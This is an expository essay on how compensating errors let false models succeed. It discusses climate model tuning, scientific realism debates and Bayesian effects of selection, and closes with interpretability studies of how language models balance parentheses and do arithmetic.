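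In its 1979 Charney Report, an American scientific panel warned that adjusting a model to match the present climate does not guarantee that its clouds will respond correctly to carbon dioxide. Climate Audit's *The "First" Assessed Likely Range for Climate Sensitivity* (2007) quotes the passage.

### How tuning makes errors cancel

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are often about a hundred kilometres wide, so they cannot simulate individual clouds. Modellers use approximate formulas instead, with parameters such as the rate at which droplets turn into rain. Measurements leave many of these parameters uncertain. With badly chosen values, the energy a model absorbs differs from the energy it emits, and its climate drifts even when nothing is forcing it to change. Modellers therefore adjust the cloud parameters until the energy balance is about right, which requires no knowledge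 of twentieth-century warming. If the model has too little cloud, making the clouds brighter corrects the balance but leaves the cloud cover wrong.

Some modellers do tune their models to match the observed warming. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg did so openly with MPI-ESM1.2. *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2* reports that an intermediate version had a sensitivity of around 7°C because of low clouds in the tropics. Its developers did not think such a model could match the observed warming, so they changed how it represented clouds, and the final version had a sensitivity of 2.77°C. The sensitivity that results from this kind of tuning is only as accurate as the forcing in the model. A modeller who took the less sensitive model in the table, used an aerosol forcing of −1.2 W/m² when the true value was −0.5 W/m², and adjusted the sensitivity until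 the model matched past warming would end up with the more sensitive one.

Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, say that a match with past warming can't be a purely empirical result, because modellers know the answer in advance. Modellers disagree about whether to use past warming when tuning their models. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015), in *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model*, describe a survey of 23 modellers in which 35 per cent rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in their decisions, while 30 per cent would not consider it at all.

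Even modellers who never adjust a parameter to fit the record can be influenced by it. Knutti points out that they choose which formulas to use, which estimates of past forcing to adopt and whether to include an uncertain effect. A group whose model matches the record poorly may look harder for mistakes than a group whose model matches it well. It may also abandon the version that failed, a kind of selection that also matters for the no-miracles argument. Through these steps, a model can end up with errors that cancel without anyone intending it.

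### Whether credit can go to part of a model

The philosophers of science Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that the success or failure of a climate model cannot be traced to particular modules, the blocks of code that represent processes such as cloud formation or ocean mixing. The modules exchange results throughout a simulation, so an error in one affects the others. Modellers also add patches that improve the whole simulation but have little justification of their own. Later work builds on these patches, which makes them hard to remove. On this view, a module cannot be judged apart from its model, and improving the module can make the whole model perform worse.

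The cloud example supports much of this argument. If a modeller used a more accurate scheme for cloud cover without changing cloud brightness, the model would reflect 34 W/m² too much sunlight. But satellites can measure cloud cover and brightness separately, and Nam and colleagues used these measurements to find both errors. Modellers can also run a simulation with and without human-made aerosols to see how much greenhouse warming the aerosols offset in that model.

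These tests do not settle how much credit each module deserves for a model's success. Chemists can split the error for a small molecule with a reference calculation, but nobody has one for the Earth. A simulation without aerosols shows how large the cancellation is in the model, but not whether the real cancellation is the same size. So Lenhard and Winsberg seem right that modellers can't fully divide the credit for a match with past warming, but too pessimistic if they mean that individual errors can't be found.

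In 2009 the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argued that, because climate models are known to contain false assumptions, scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose instead of trying to confirm it as a whole. A match with past warming is evidence of adequacy only if the match is more likely when the model is adequate for that purpose than when it isn't.

Both models in the table fit the past, so the fit is no reason to prefer either for projecting a world without aerosols. They would be equally good for a world in which aerosol and greenhouse forcing keep growing in proportion. Knutti similarly says of real models that projections for the next few decades are not sensitive to the size of the aerosol forcing, as long as the ratio of sulphate to greenhouse forcing stays similar. A model with compensating errors can therefore be adequate for one purpose but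 not another, and the modeller has to know which conditions keep the errors in balance.

### Whether data used in tuning can confirm a model

Many scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also count as evidence for it. Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl challenged this rule in 2013 with a Bayesian argument. On their account, data support one hypothesis over another to the extent that the data are more probable under the first. Tuning is then a comparison of hypotheses, since the data support some parameter values over others, and the same data can also support one type of model over another.

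Imagine two types of model, each with ten equally plausible parameter settings. The first type includes only natural influences such as the Sun and volcanoes, and no setting reproduces the observed warming. The second also includes greenhouse gases and aerosols, and three settings reproduce it. The warming record then supports the second type over the first, even if modellers used that record to pick the three settings. It does not favour any of the three over the others, although they may have very different sensitivities. Real models resemble this example in one respect, since Knutti notes that natural forcings alone cannot explain the observed pattern of warming, even when researchers inflate the response to them.

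Mathias Frisch argued in 2015 that a successful prediction can support a model more strongly than a fit to known data, and that it does so in the case of climate model tuning. One reason is that modellers who can adjust enough parameters may match the observed warming even if the model misrepresents clouds and aerosols, because the errors can compensate for each other. Tuning cannot explain a match with data that the developers could not have used.

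The Bayesian calculation can allow for this, because a type of model that could have fitted almost any record gets little support from fitting the actual one. But the calculation needs a list of the settings that modellers might have used and how plausible each was beforehand, and nobody has one for the CMIP models. Knutti, who also treats the warming record as a constraint on parameters, warns against reading the collection of models as a proper Bayesian result, partly because the starting probabilities are unclear. Steele and Werndl have the stronger argument in principle, since data can be used twice if they are counted correctly. In practice climate scientists can't do the counting, so Frisch's preference for data not used in tuning is sensible.

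For the same reason, Knutti says, the familiar graph of simulated and observed temperatures gives a consistent explanation of past warming but does not independently test the models. Researchers base the case that humans caused most of the recent warming on patterns in space and time, and they can make it even after removing the global average trend.

### Testing the parts separately

Modellers can cite other evidence against the charge that their success comes from adjustment. The IPCC's *Frequently Asked Question 8.1* bases confidence in models on established physics and on their ability to simulate both the observed climate and past changes, though it lists clouds as a significant limitation. This evidence can test climate sensitivity and aerosol effects separately, or at least in different combinations from the twentieth-century record.

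Geographical patterns can reveal errors that disappear in a global average. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, found that models generally reproduced past temperatures, but for different reasons. In three of the models, the tropics warmed too much and the Arctic too little by comparison, because the forcing was in the wrong places. They also concluded that scientists can't weight projections by how well models reproduce twentieth-century warming, because future warming depends much more on a model's feedbacks.

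Volcanic eruptions provide a forcing independent of industrial pollution. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put sulphate particles high in the atmosphere, where they reflected sunlight for a couple of years and cooled the planet. A model with too high a sensitivity should cool too much in response. However, the forcing ends before the climate has fully responded, and the temperature over a year or two depends heavily on how much heat the ocean releases. One estimate of sensitivity from Pinatubo, listed by Skeptical Science, is 1.7 to 4.1°C, a range that includes both models in the table. Researchers at the International Pacific Research Center studied how well a similar eruption could constrain sensitivity and were doubtful, given the measurements available.

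Past climate changes were larger and lasted longer than twentieth-century warming. At the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the world was 4 to 7°C colder than today, according to the estimate Schwartz cites. There were no industrial aerosols then, so their cooling could not compensate for a sensitivity that is too high. Studies of the ice age still disagree about sensitivity. Among those on Skeptical Science's list, one gives 3°C, plus or minus 1°C, and another gives 1.3 to 2.3°C. Researchers have to reconstruct both the temperature and the forcing, including the effects of ice sheets and natural dust.

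The ice age can still rule out some models. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues used it to test CESM2, an American model with a sensitivity above 5°C. CESM2 made the ice age more than 11°C colder than the preindustrial climate, far more than the evidence supports. They traced the excess cooling to how the model's clouds changed the amount of sunlight reflected, and concluded that its projections of future warming were probably too high.

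## When a success may be credited to the theory

Drude, Sommerfeld and many later modellers made accurate predictions partly because their errors cancelled. Scientists still treat successful predictions as a sign that a theory is true, and philosophers disagree about when this inference is justified.

### The no-miracles argument

J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam used the no-miracles argument for slightly different purposes. In the 1960s Smart used it against the view that electrons and other unobservable things are only convenient fictions for summarizing observations. He argued that unless electrons exist, it is a cosmic coincidence that so many observations fit together just as if they did. Putnam's 1975 version starts from the success of science as a whole. He held that this success would be a miracle without realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true.

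Later writers often apply the argument to one theory at a time. Lyons (2003), in *Explaining the Success of a Scientific Theory*, sets out this version in seven steps. A shorter form is:

1. The theory is successful.
2. If the theory were true, its success would be expected.
3. Calling the success a miracle explains nothing.
4. Apart from the theory's truth, there is no other explanation of its success.
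5. So we are justified in believing that the theory is true.

Compensating errors are an objection to step 4. Drude's Lorenz number was close to the measured value because his two errors offset each other, and this explanation does not require his theory to be true.

Smart's version is harder to attack in this way because it concerns a great many observations of different kinds. Two errors cancelling in one number is only a small coincidence. For a false theory to match all those observations by compensation, its errors would have to cancel repeatedly, in quantities that depend on them differently. Drude's errors did not cancel even in the thermopower.

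Compensating errors also weaken step 2 once realists replace "true" with "approximately true", as most do. The spinless wave theory of hydrogen corrects one of Sommerfeld's two omissions but predicts the fine structure much less accurately. Lyons gives a more extreme example, in which a theory extremely close to current physics fails completely. The only change is that the electron's charge is higher by one part in a billion billion. Ordinary matter is neutral because the charges of its electrons and protons cancel, so under the altered theory all matter is charged and repels other matter and, as Lyons puts it, no universe exists.

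Lyons also argues that even a true theory may not succeed, because scientists need further assumptions to predict anything from it, and those may be false. A realist might answer that scientists keep only the assumptions that work. Lyons replies that this explains success partly by success, and that truth adds little to the explanation.

### Exceptions to the rule

When realists reply that Drude's success was one fluke and does not refute a general rule, they are claiming only that most successful theories are approximately true. *Miraculous Success?* (Saatsi and Vickers, 2011) defends this position. It rejects the stronger view, which it calls "naive optimism", that the truth of a theory's essential assumptions explains every significant novel success. The reason is Gustav Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction.

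In 1882 Kirchhoff derived a formula for how light spreads after passing through a hole in a screen. He assumed that the light wave in the hole is the same as if the screen were absent, and that directly behind the solid part of the screen both the wave and its rate of change are zero. These assumptions misdescribe the light considerably. They also contradict each other, because if the wave and its rate of change were both zero along any stretch of the screen, the wave would have to be zero everywhere, including in the hole. Yet the formula is extremely accurate when the hole is at least several wavelengths wide, and physicists still use it.

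Kirchhoff's derivation needs both assumptions, so a realist can't dismiss them as idle. Saatsi and Vickers conclude that something other than truth explains some theories' success, but that realism survives if Kirchhoff's case has peculiarities that most of science lacks. They disagree with the philosopher James Ladyman, who argued that if something other than truth can explain the success of some theories, it ought to explain the success of all of them. Ladyman's inference does seem hasty, because whatever explains Kirchhoff's success may not apply to other theories.

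The reply about most theories helps someone judge a particular theory only if accidental successes are rare among theories of that kind, and these are hard to count. Physicists did not know in 1920 that Sommerfeld's formula rested on two omissions, so a survey taken then would have listed it among the successes of a true theory. The rate of accidental successes also depends on how people arrive at their theories, and is likely to be much higher among models that their makers adjusted until they fitted.

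### Tests for credit

Philosophers have therefore looked for more specific signs that a theory deserves credit. These signs are easiest to compare in a made-up case, where a town's registrar predicts each year's change in population as births minus deaths, leaving out people who move in or out.

| | Births | Deaths | Arrivals | Departures | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
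| Ordinary year | 120 | 100 | 50 | 50 | +20 | +20 |
| Year the mine closes | 120 | 100 | 10 | 130 | −100 | +20 |

In ordinary years the prediction is exact because the two omissions cancel. This success can be credited to the model's account of births and deaths, but not to its assumption that nobody moves.

In the 1990s Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed selective realism, which credits only the parts of a theory responsible for its success. Selective realists look for these parts in false theories. Vickers calls them "success fuelling" components in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*. Their favourite example is Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is waves in an invisible substance, the ether. Fresnel's equations don't depend on what the ether is, so a realist can reject the ether and keep the equations.

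The registrar's prediction, however, does depend on the assumption that nobody moves. Without it, the total can't be predicted from births and deaths. The test therefore credits a false assumption. A selective realist could reply that the prediction needs only the weaker claim that as many people arrive as leave, which is true in ordinary years. But only someone who already knew that people were moving would think to weaken the assumption this way. The weaker claim also gives no reason to expect the balance to last.

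John Worrall argued in 1989 that a theory's equations often survive after its account of what the world contains is abandoned. Fresnel derived his equations for light by assuming an ether, and they reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which does not depend on one. Structural realists therefore credit the mathematical relations in a successful theory and withhold belief from the rest.

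A better model of the town would add arrivals and subtract departures. The registrar's two terms survive in it, so this test correctly credits only births and deaths. But nobody can apply the test until the better model exists. It also gives too much credit if one compares only the final formulas. In ordinary years the two models give the same formula, just as Sommerfeld's formula survives intact in Dirac's theory, and Vickers defends Sommerfeld's success on the basis of shared structure. To tell whether a surviving formula is right because of a cancellation, one has to compare the steps that lead to it.

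**Agreement of independent measurements.** Forster (2007), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, proposed that a theory succeeds when independent measurements of a quantity it postulates agree. He wanted to separate a good fit from a "fudged fit". Helgeson, in *The Confirmational Significance of Agreeing Measurements*, calls such agreement intuitively compelling evidence that a theory is on the right track, but asks exactly what conclusion it warrants.

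Drude's theory fails this test. If we put the measured Lorenz number and his value for the electrons' speed into his formula, we get a heat capacity of about 3.3k_B per electron. The heat capacity measured in cold potassium, scaled up to room temperature, is about 0.08k_B per electron, roughly forty times smaller.

In the town, the registrar can infer 120 − 20 = 100 deaths from the births and the change in population between two censuses. The burial records also show 100, so the model wrongly passes, because the arrivals and departures it omits cancel in town-wide totals. Suppose births and deaths are split evenly between the north and south sides, everyone who arrives settles in the north, and everyone who leaves comes from the south. The north then grows by 60, which implies 60 − 60 = 0 deaths there, but the records show 50. The test works when the measurements depend on the suspected errors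 in different proportions.

**Novel prediction.** Many realists give extra weight to predictions of facts that the theory's inventor did not use in building it. In *The Case of Early Copernicanism*, Crupi (2025) proposes that a fact F strongly supports a theory if F follows from the theory together with some other facts E, but not from the theory alone, and is logically independent of E. This version does not depend on what the inventor knew or intended.

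Crupi uses this idea to defend the early followers of Copernicus against the charge that they were right by luck. For example, Venus and Mercury never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. In Copernicus's system, this follows once other observations show that the two planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit. The basic assumptions of the Earth-centred system don't imply it, so astronomers had to add an assumption to account for it. Crupi compares the idea to cross-validation in statistics, in which researchers fit a model to one part of the data and test it on another.

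The registrar's model meets Crupi's conditions. The change between censuses follows from the model and the register of births and deaths together, but from neither alone. In another ordinary year, with 90 births and 110 deaths, the model correctly predicts a fall of 20, although nobody used that year's figures to build it. It passes because the data are new but the conditions are the same. Real theories have the same problem. Crupi notes that the Earth-centred system also earns strong support by this standard, from the phases of Mars. Lyons lists thirteen theories, including Bohr's model of the atom and Fresnel's theory, that made successful novel predictions although they are false by present standards.

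Correcting only one of the two errors can also test whether a success can be credited to the theory. Adding arrivals alone changes the registrar's prediction from +20 to +70, and subtracting departures alone changes it to −30. Either result shows that the success depended on the errors cancelling.

As with the model y = 10, the result depends on where one applies the test. In the year the mine closes, subtracting departures alone changes the prediction from +20 to −110, when the true figure is −100. The prediction improves so much that one would not suspect the registrar had also left out arrivals. The test can also be too strict. Drude's theory fails it, although he was right that the same electrons carry charge and heat. Some of a theory's assumptions may deserve credit even when a failed correction shows that others do not.

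### Explaining success without truth

Antirealists have tried to explain success without assuming that theories are even approximately true. Bas van Fraassen compared science to natural selection. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones we have are successful, just as the animals we see are those whose ancestors survived.

Realists object that selection explains why science contains successful theories but not why a particular theory succeeds. If a school admits only pupils who passed an exam, its admission rule explains why all its pupils passed, but not why Anna did. Lyons notes that van Fraassen was the first to recognize this limit. The rule also gives no reason to expect Anna to pass the next exam. Compensating errors supply part of the missing explanation. Selection can explain why a model with cancelling errors was kept, and the cancellation explains why that model fits.

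Kyle Stanford's explanation, known as predictive similarity, is that a successful false theory makes predictions close to those of the true one. Unlike van Fraassen's account, it applies to individual theories, but it comes close to restating the success. If the true theory predicts what happens, then to say that another theory's predictions are close to those of the true theory is mostly to say that they are accurate.

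Lyons defends a related idea, "modest surrealism". On this view, a theory succeeds because the real mechanisms produce the relevant phenomena observed so far, and some not yet observed, that the theory's mechanisms would produce if they existed. In the town, everything so far has happened almost as if nobody moved. Lyons points out that this could explain the success of all thirteen theories on the list, while truth can't explain the success of any.

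Lyons admits that modest surrealism does not specify where the fit will end, but replies that approximate truth is equally vague. This is a serious gap for someone deciding whether to rely on a model. An explanation in terms of specific errors does better because it implies that the registrar's predictions will fail when arrivals and departures stop balancing.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg points to simulations in which researchers add a falsehood on purpose. A shock wave in air, such as the one from an explosion, is far thinner than the cells into which a simulation divides space, so the simulated pressure oscillates behind the shock. In 1950 John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer solved this by giving the simulated air an artificial viscosity, a resistance to flow much larger than that of real air. The added viscosity spreads the shock over several cells and damps the oscillations. Winsberg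 argues that such techniques are reliable without being true, and that researchers trust them largely because they have worked in many applications.

The excessive viscosity is an error introduced deliberately to compensate for another, the coarse grid. Removing only the viscosity brings the oscillations back. But the simulation also obeys the laws that conserve mass, momentum and energy, and these fix how much the pressure and density change across the shock, whatever the viscosity inside it. Researchers can therefore trust those values but not the simulated thickness of the shock. The example supports Winsberg's claim that a false assumption can be indispensable, but a realist can still credit the conservation laws for much of the success.

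### The discoverer, the result and the theory

People also disagree about credit because they are judging different things. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. In a common version, a clock has stopped at noon, and a person who happens to look at it at noon correctly believes that it is noon. Norton (2025), in *Science Progresses with Gettier-Like Cases*, finds similar cases throughout the history of science, in which a scientist uses a method that later scientists judge unreliable but gets a result that they accept.

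Edwin Hubble's law is one of Norton's examples. In 1929 Hubble reported that galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distances. He had estimated the distances from pulsating stars called Cepheids. He didn't know that there are two types of Cepheid, and his estimates assumed the wrong one. All his distances were too small by a factor of 6 or 7. Because the factor was nearly the same for every galaxy, correcting the distances left speed proportional to distance and changed only the constant of proportionality, from 500 to about 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years).

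Hubble deserves credit for discovering the law, since he used the best methods he had. Later measurements strongly support his result that speed is proportional to distance, but they give no support to his distance scale. Someone who says that Hubble "was right" may mean his methods, the law or the distance scale, and the claim is false if it means the distance scale.

Norton (2026), in *Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress*, adds more examples. In each, he looks for an "unanticipated saving factor", something in the method that works for reasons the scientist could not have known. One example is James Bradley's 1729 explanation of why the Earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of stars. Bradley combined the speeds of the Earth and of light by Newton's rule, which relativity later replaced. The rule gives the wrong speed for the light, but at the Earth's orbital speed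 its error in the angle is only about five parts in a billion.

Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics in 1824 while believing that heat is a substance engines never use up. Norton suggests this error helped him. Carnot thought all the heat had to go somewhere, so he included a cold body to receive it, and every heat engine does need one. Someone who knew that engines turn heat into work might have left the cold body out of an ideal engine.

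Not all of these saving factors are cancellations. Hubble's error rescaled every distance equally, and Bradley's error was too small to matter. But Norton's distinction between a result and its original justification also applies to compensating errors. Spectroscopy and Dirac's theory support Sommerfeld's formula, and Sommerfeld deserves credit for finding it, but neither the support for the formula nor the credit he deserves is evidence for his electron orbits.

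Norton concludes, optimistically, that scientists proceed responsibly with imperfect methods and that their successors repair the evidence. That is fair to the discoverers, but Norton's examples are all celebrated discoveries, and historians rarely celebrate a flawed method that led to a false result. Norton acknowledges that the same methods also produced many false results, and that scientists at the time could not tell which parts of their methods would survive. People who had to act on those results did not have the later repairs.

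### Success after a search

Selection affects how much evidence a success provides, and a simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that before any test a theory has a probability of 0.2 of being right. If it is right, it fits the data with probability 0.9, and if it is wrong, with probability 0.02. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is right once it has fitted is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.92.

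Now suppose that, when the basic idea is wrong, researchers try 50 variants of it and report the best. If each variant independently has a 0.02 chance of fitting, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. The probability that the reported theory is right becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.64) ≈ 0.26.

A reader who sees only the successful fit can't tell these situations apart. Even if searching variants of the right idea were certain to find a fit, the second figure would rise only to 0.28.

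A new test can restore the evidence if a wrong variant is unlikely to pass it. If a wrong variant has only a 0.02 chance of passing, a pass raises the probability from 0.26 to 0.94. But a variant whose errors cancelled on the first data will probably also fit new data gathered under the same conditions, such as another ordinary year in the registrar's town. If its chance of passing again is 0.8, a pass raises the probability only from 0.26 to 0.28.

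The result also depends on the starting figure of 0.2. Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the no-miracles argument ignores this figure and so commits the base-rate fallacy. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, illustrates the fallacy with a medical test. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Only about 2 per cent of those who test positive have the disease. Likewise, if only one theory in a thousand were right, a fit would raise the probability in the first calculation to just 0.04. Realists can't simply assume a higher starting figure, because they and antirealists disagree about how often theories are right.

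Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2018 that the success rate of a whole field limits how low the starting figure can be. Let k be the highest probability with which a wrong theory succeeds. Successes come either from right theories or from wrong ones, so

P(success) ≤ P(right) + k, and therefore P(right) ≥ P(success) − k.

If half the theories tested in a field succeed and k is 0.02, at least 48 per cent of them must be right.

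This reply works only if k is small, and searching through variants makes it large. In the example with 50 variants, researchers report a fit about 69 per cent of the time, but k is 0.64, so the inequality guarantees only that at least about 5 per cent of the theories are right. Counting every discarded variant as a separate failed theory would lower both the success rate and k, but researchers seldom publish their failures. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender had already objected in 2004 that nobody can count or fairly sample all the theories that scientists considered.

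Florian Boge raised two further objections in 2020. One was that we may learn little about a new theory from the success of earlier ones, just as we may learn little about an untested forecaster from the record of some ancient Greek weather forecasters. Nyström answers that without information that sets the new theory apart, it is reasonable to treat it as a random pick from the field, and that anyone who thinks it differs has to say how.

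Boge's other objection concerns theories that contradict one another. Suppose a field has five groups of 20 theories, theories from different groups can't both be right, and 90 of the 100 theories succeed. At most 20 can be right, so at least 70 of the successful ones are wrong. Nyström accepts this kind of arithmetic but argues that it shows that wrong theories in that field often succeed, so k is large, and not that the success rate is a bad guide to future success. A small real example is the set of climate models that all match past warming despite having incompatible sensitivities.

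Nyström's conclusion concerns only the argument's logic. Dawid and Hartmann's version is valid, but realists still have to show that wrong theories rarely succeed. Compensating errors make that hard to show when researchers can adjust their models or choose among many versions.

Training a neural network is also a search that keeps what fits. It changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on the training examples. The figures above don't apply directly, because they assume 50 independent variants. But, as with functionals trained only on energies, a score based on outputs alone does not distinguish a sound method from internal errors that cancel on every training example. Developers then usually test the network on examples held back from training, often from the same source. A network whose errors cancel on the training examples is likely to pass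 this test too, like the variant with a 0.8 chance of fitting again.

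## Language models that balance parentheses and add numbers

To find errors that cancel inside a neural network, researchers need a way to tell which components are in error. A physical theory can be compared with what it describes. Drude's value for the speed of electrons was wrong because real electrons move faster. But a neuron in a language model doesn't describe anything in the way a theory does, and nobody specified what it should do. Researchers therefore have to choose a standard, and their choice affects which components count as mistaken.

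### What counts as an error in a component

Suppose a language model has to complete the line of code "print(str(str(454". Three parentheses are open, so the right next token is ")))".

A researcher could judge a component by which token its own contribution to the logits favours. By this standard, a component that favours "))" here is in error. The standard is easy to apply, but it can lead researchers to classify useful components as wrong. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==". They found features, patterns of activity that each respond to something recognizable, that add 4 and 5 and push the model towards answering 9. The right answer is 27, but the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result.

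The same component can also help in one task and hurt in another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes an attention head that lowers the right answer's score in two rule-following tasks. When the researchers removed this head in an antonym task, the right answer's score fell.

Another standard is a component's effect on the loss, the penalty that training reduces. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the token that comes next. A researcher ablates the component and counts it as harmful if the average loss falls. By this standard, the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that consistently oppose the right answer may still be useful, because they could prevent overconfidence. However, the standard can't identify compensating errors, because if two components offset each other, removing either one raises the loss and both count as helpful.

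Researchers can also compare a component with its role in an idealized algorithm. For parentheses, the algorithm could add one for every opening parenthesis, subtract one for every closing parenthesis, and output the number still open. A component that should hold this count but holds 2 when the count is 3 is wrong, even if a later component corrects the count. This comparison is the closest equivalent to checking a physical theory against the world, but it works only if the network uses that algorithm.

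Researchers often disagree about which algorithm a model uses. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a method called "Clock", which is like turning a clock's hand. Other researchers find a large collection of partial rules. A neuron that looks wrong under one account may be working correctly under the other.

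### Sound and faulty components

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) judged each component by what it promotes on its own. They tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on unfinished lines of code like the one above, each containing a random number from 100 to 999 and needing one to four closing parentheses. All seven models have a single token for each of these endings, so the right answer was always one token.

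Every model scored 99 or 100 per cent when the line needed one or two parentheses. Most did much worse on the longer endings:

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues used the logit lens to find out which token each component favoured. A network turns its final running sum into logits by multiplying it by a fixed matrix W. The logit lens multiplies a single component's output h by the same matrix to get hW, which contains a score for every token. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if its score for the right ending was at least as high as its score for each of the other three.

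A component that always favoured "))" would be right whenever the line needed two parentheses and wrong whenever it needed a different number, so high accuracy on one ending is weak evidence that a component does anything like counting. Rai and colleagues called a component's mechanism sound if it was at least 70 per cent accurate on more than one ending, and faulty otherwise. By this measure, only 7 of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads and 6 of its 131,072 neurons were sound. One of these heads was right almost every time on all four endings, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent. That head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open.

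Neurons have a more limited range because each adds a fixed list of token scores, multiplied by an activation that depends on the input and can be negative. One neuron in CodeLlama favours both ")))" and "))))" over ")" when its activation is positive. Its average activation was −1.04 when the line needed one parenthesis, which reversed the scores' signs and favoured ")". When the line needed four, the average was 1.29, so the neuron promoted the right ending but also ")))". Rai and colleagues call this "noisy promotion". They found no components that reliably promoted an ending only when it was right.

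They concluded that the models have sound components but fail because faulty ones outweigh them. To test this, they ranked the attention heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent on endings of three and four parentheses. Sixty heads were enough for every model on every ending, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses.

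Strengthening these heads had little effect on other programming tasks. With twenty heads strengthened, CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell from 30.5 to 29.9 per cent, and Llama 2's rose from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent. The researchers also tried the method on arithmetic, ranking the heads again for that task. Strengthening thirty heads raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14 to 35 per cent, but GPT-2 XL still got every addition wrong.

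The experiment is good evidence that the models contain the right answer in a usable form, but weaker evidence about why they fail. A logit is a sum, so whenever a model gives a wrong answer, the contributions favouring that answer must have outweighed those favouring the right one. The result for GPT-2 Small is also hard to explain, because its heads were about as reliable as those of GPT-2 Medium, where the method worked. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to an "unexplored factor".

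Strengthening useful components can also make a model worse. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten heads had raised accuracy to about 100 per cent. When the researchers also strengthened five more heads, which help with the task at earlier positions in the text, accuracy fell to 4 per cent.

### Competition and cancellation

A network is right in spite of its errors if sound components outweigh faulty ones, but if two faulty components offset each other, it may be right only because it has both. The table shows an invented network in which the errors cancel. Each row gives the logits that one component adds for a line that needs three parentheses.

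| Component | )) | ))) | )))) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron C | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Neuron D | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Neurons C and D each raise the score of a wrong ending, but their contributions cancel, and the network correctly chooses ")))". Suppose D fires only when the innermost item is a number. If the line is instead "print(str(str(name", D contributes nothing. The totals become −4, 3 and 4, and the network adds one parenthesis too many.

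Ablating neuron C on the original line would have revealed the problem. The totals would be 4, 3 and −4, so the network would output "))". Ablating both neurons would leave the right answer in place. A network can also have competition without cancellation. Suppose that neuron D never existed and that neuron C's votes were half as large. The totals would be −2, 3 and 2, so the network would still be right, but ablating C would increase the right answer's lead.

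Strengthening the sound heads doesn't distinguish the two patterns, because it can correct the answer even when the failure came from a cancellation that broke down. On the line that contains a name, for example, doubling the outputs of heads A and B gives the correct ")))" a logit of 6, against 4 for "))))". The improvements that Rai and colleagues achieved are therefore compatible with either pattern.

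Their results show only competition between components that promote the right answer and components that promote wrong ones. They did not take prompts that a model answered correctly and remove faulty components one at a time, the experiment that could expose a cancellation. They also acknowledge that treating the logits as a simple sum may miss components that suppress noise. *Competition of Mechanisms*, by Ortu, Jin and colleagues, also traces how one of several competing mechanisms comes to dominate a model's prediction.

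### Addition by partial rules

Arithmetic is a harder case, because a model can be right even if no single component identifies the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They chose problems in which every number was a single token, and used activation patching to find the circuit of components that mattered. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. In the later half of the network, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for good performance.

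Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 when the result of a subtraction is in that range. If the answer is 158, a second neuron might raise the scores of all numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 140 to 160. Each rule also raises the scores of wrong answers, but only 158 gets a higher score from all three. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

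They tested the account by removing all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems covered by the rule, and by less on other problems. They also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but these neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit. The failures therefore seemed to come from weak support for the right answer rather than missing rules.

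Anthropic's researchers found a more orderly arrangement when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path combines a value near 36 with a value near 60 to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95.

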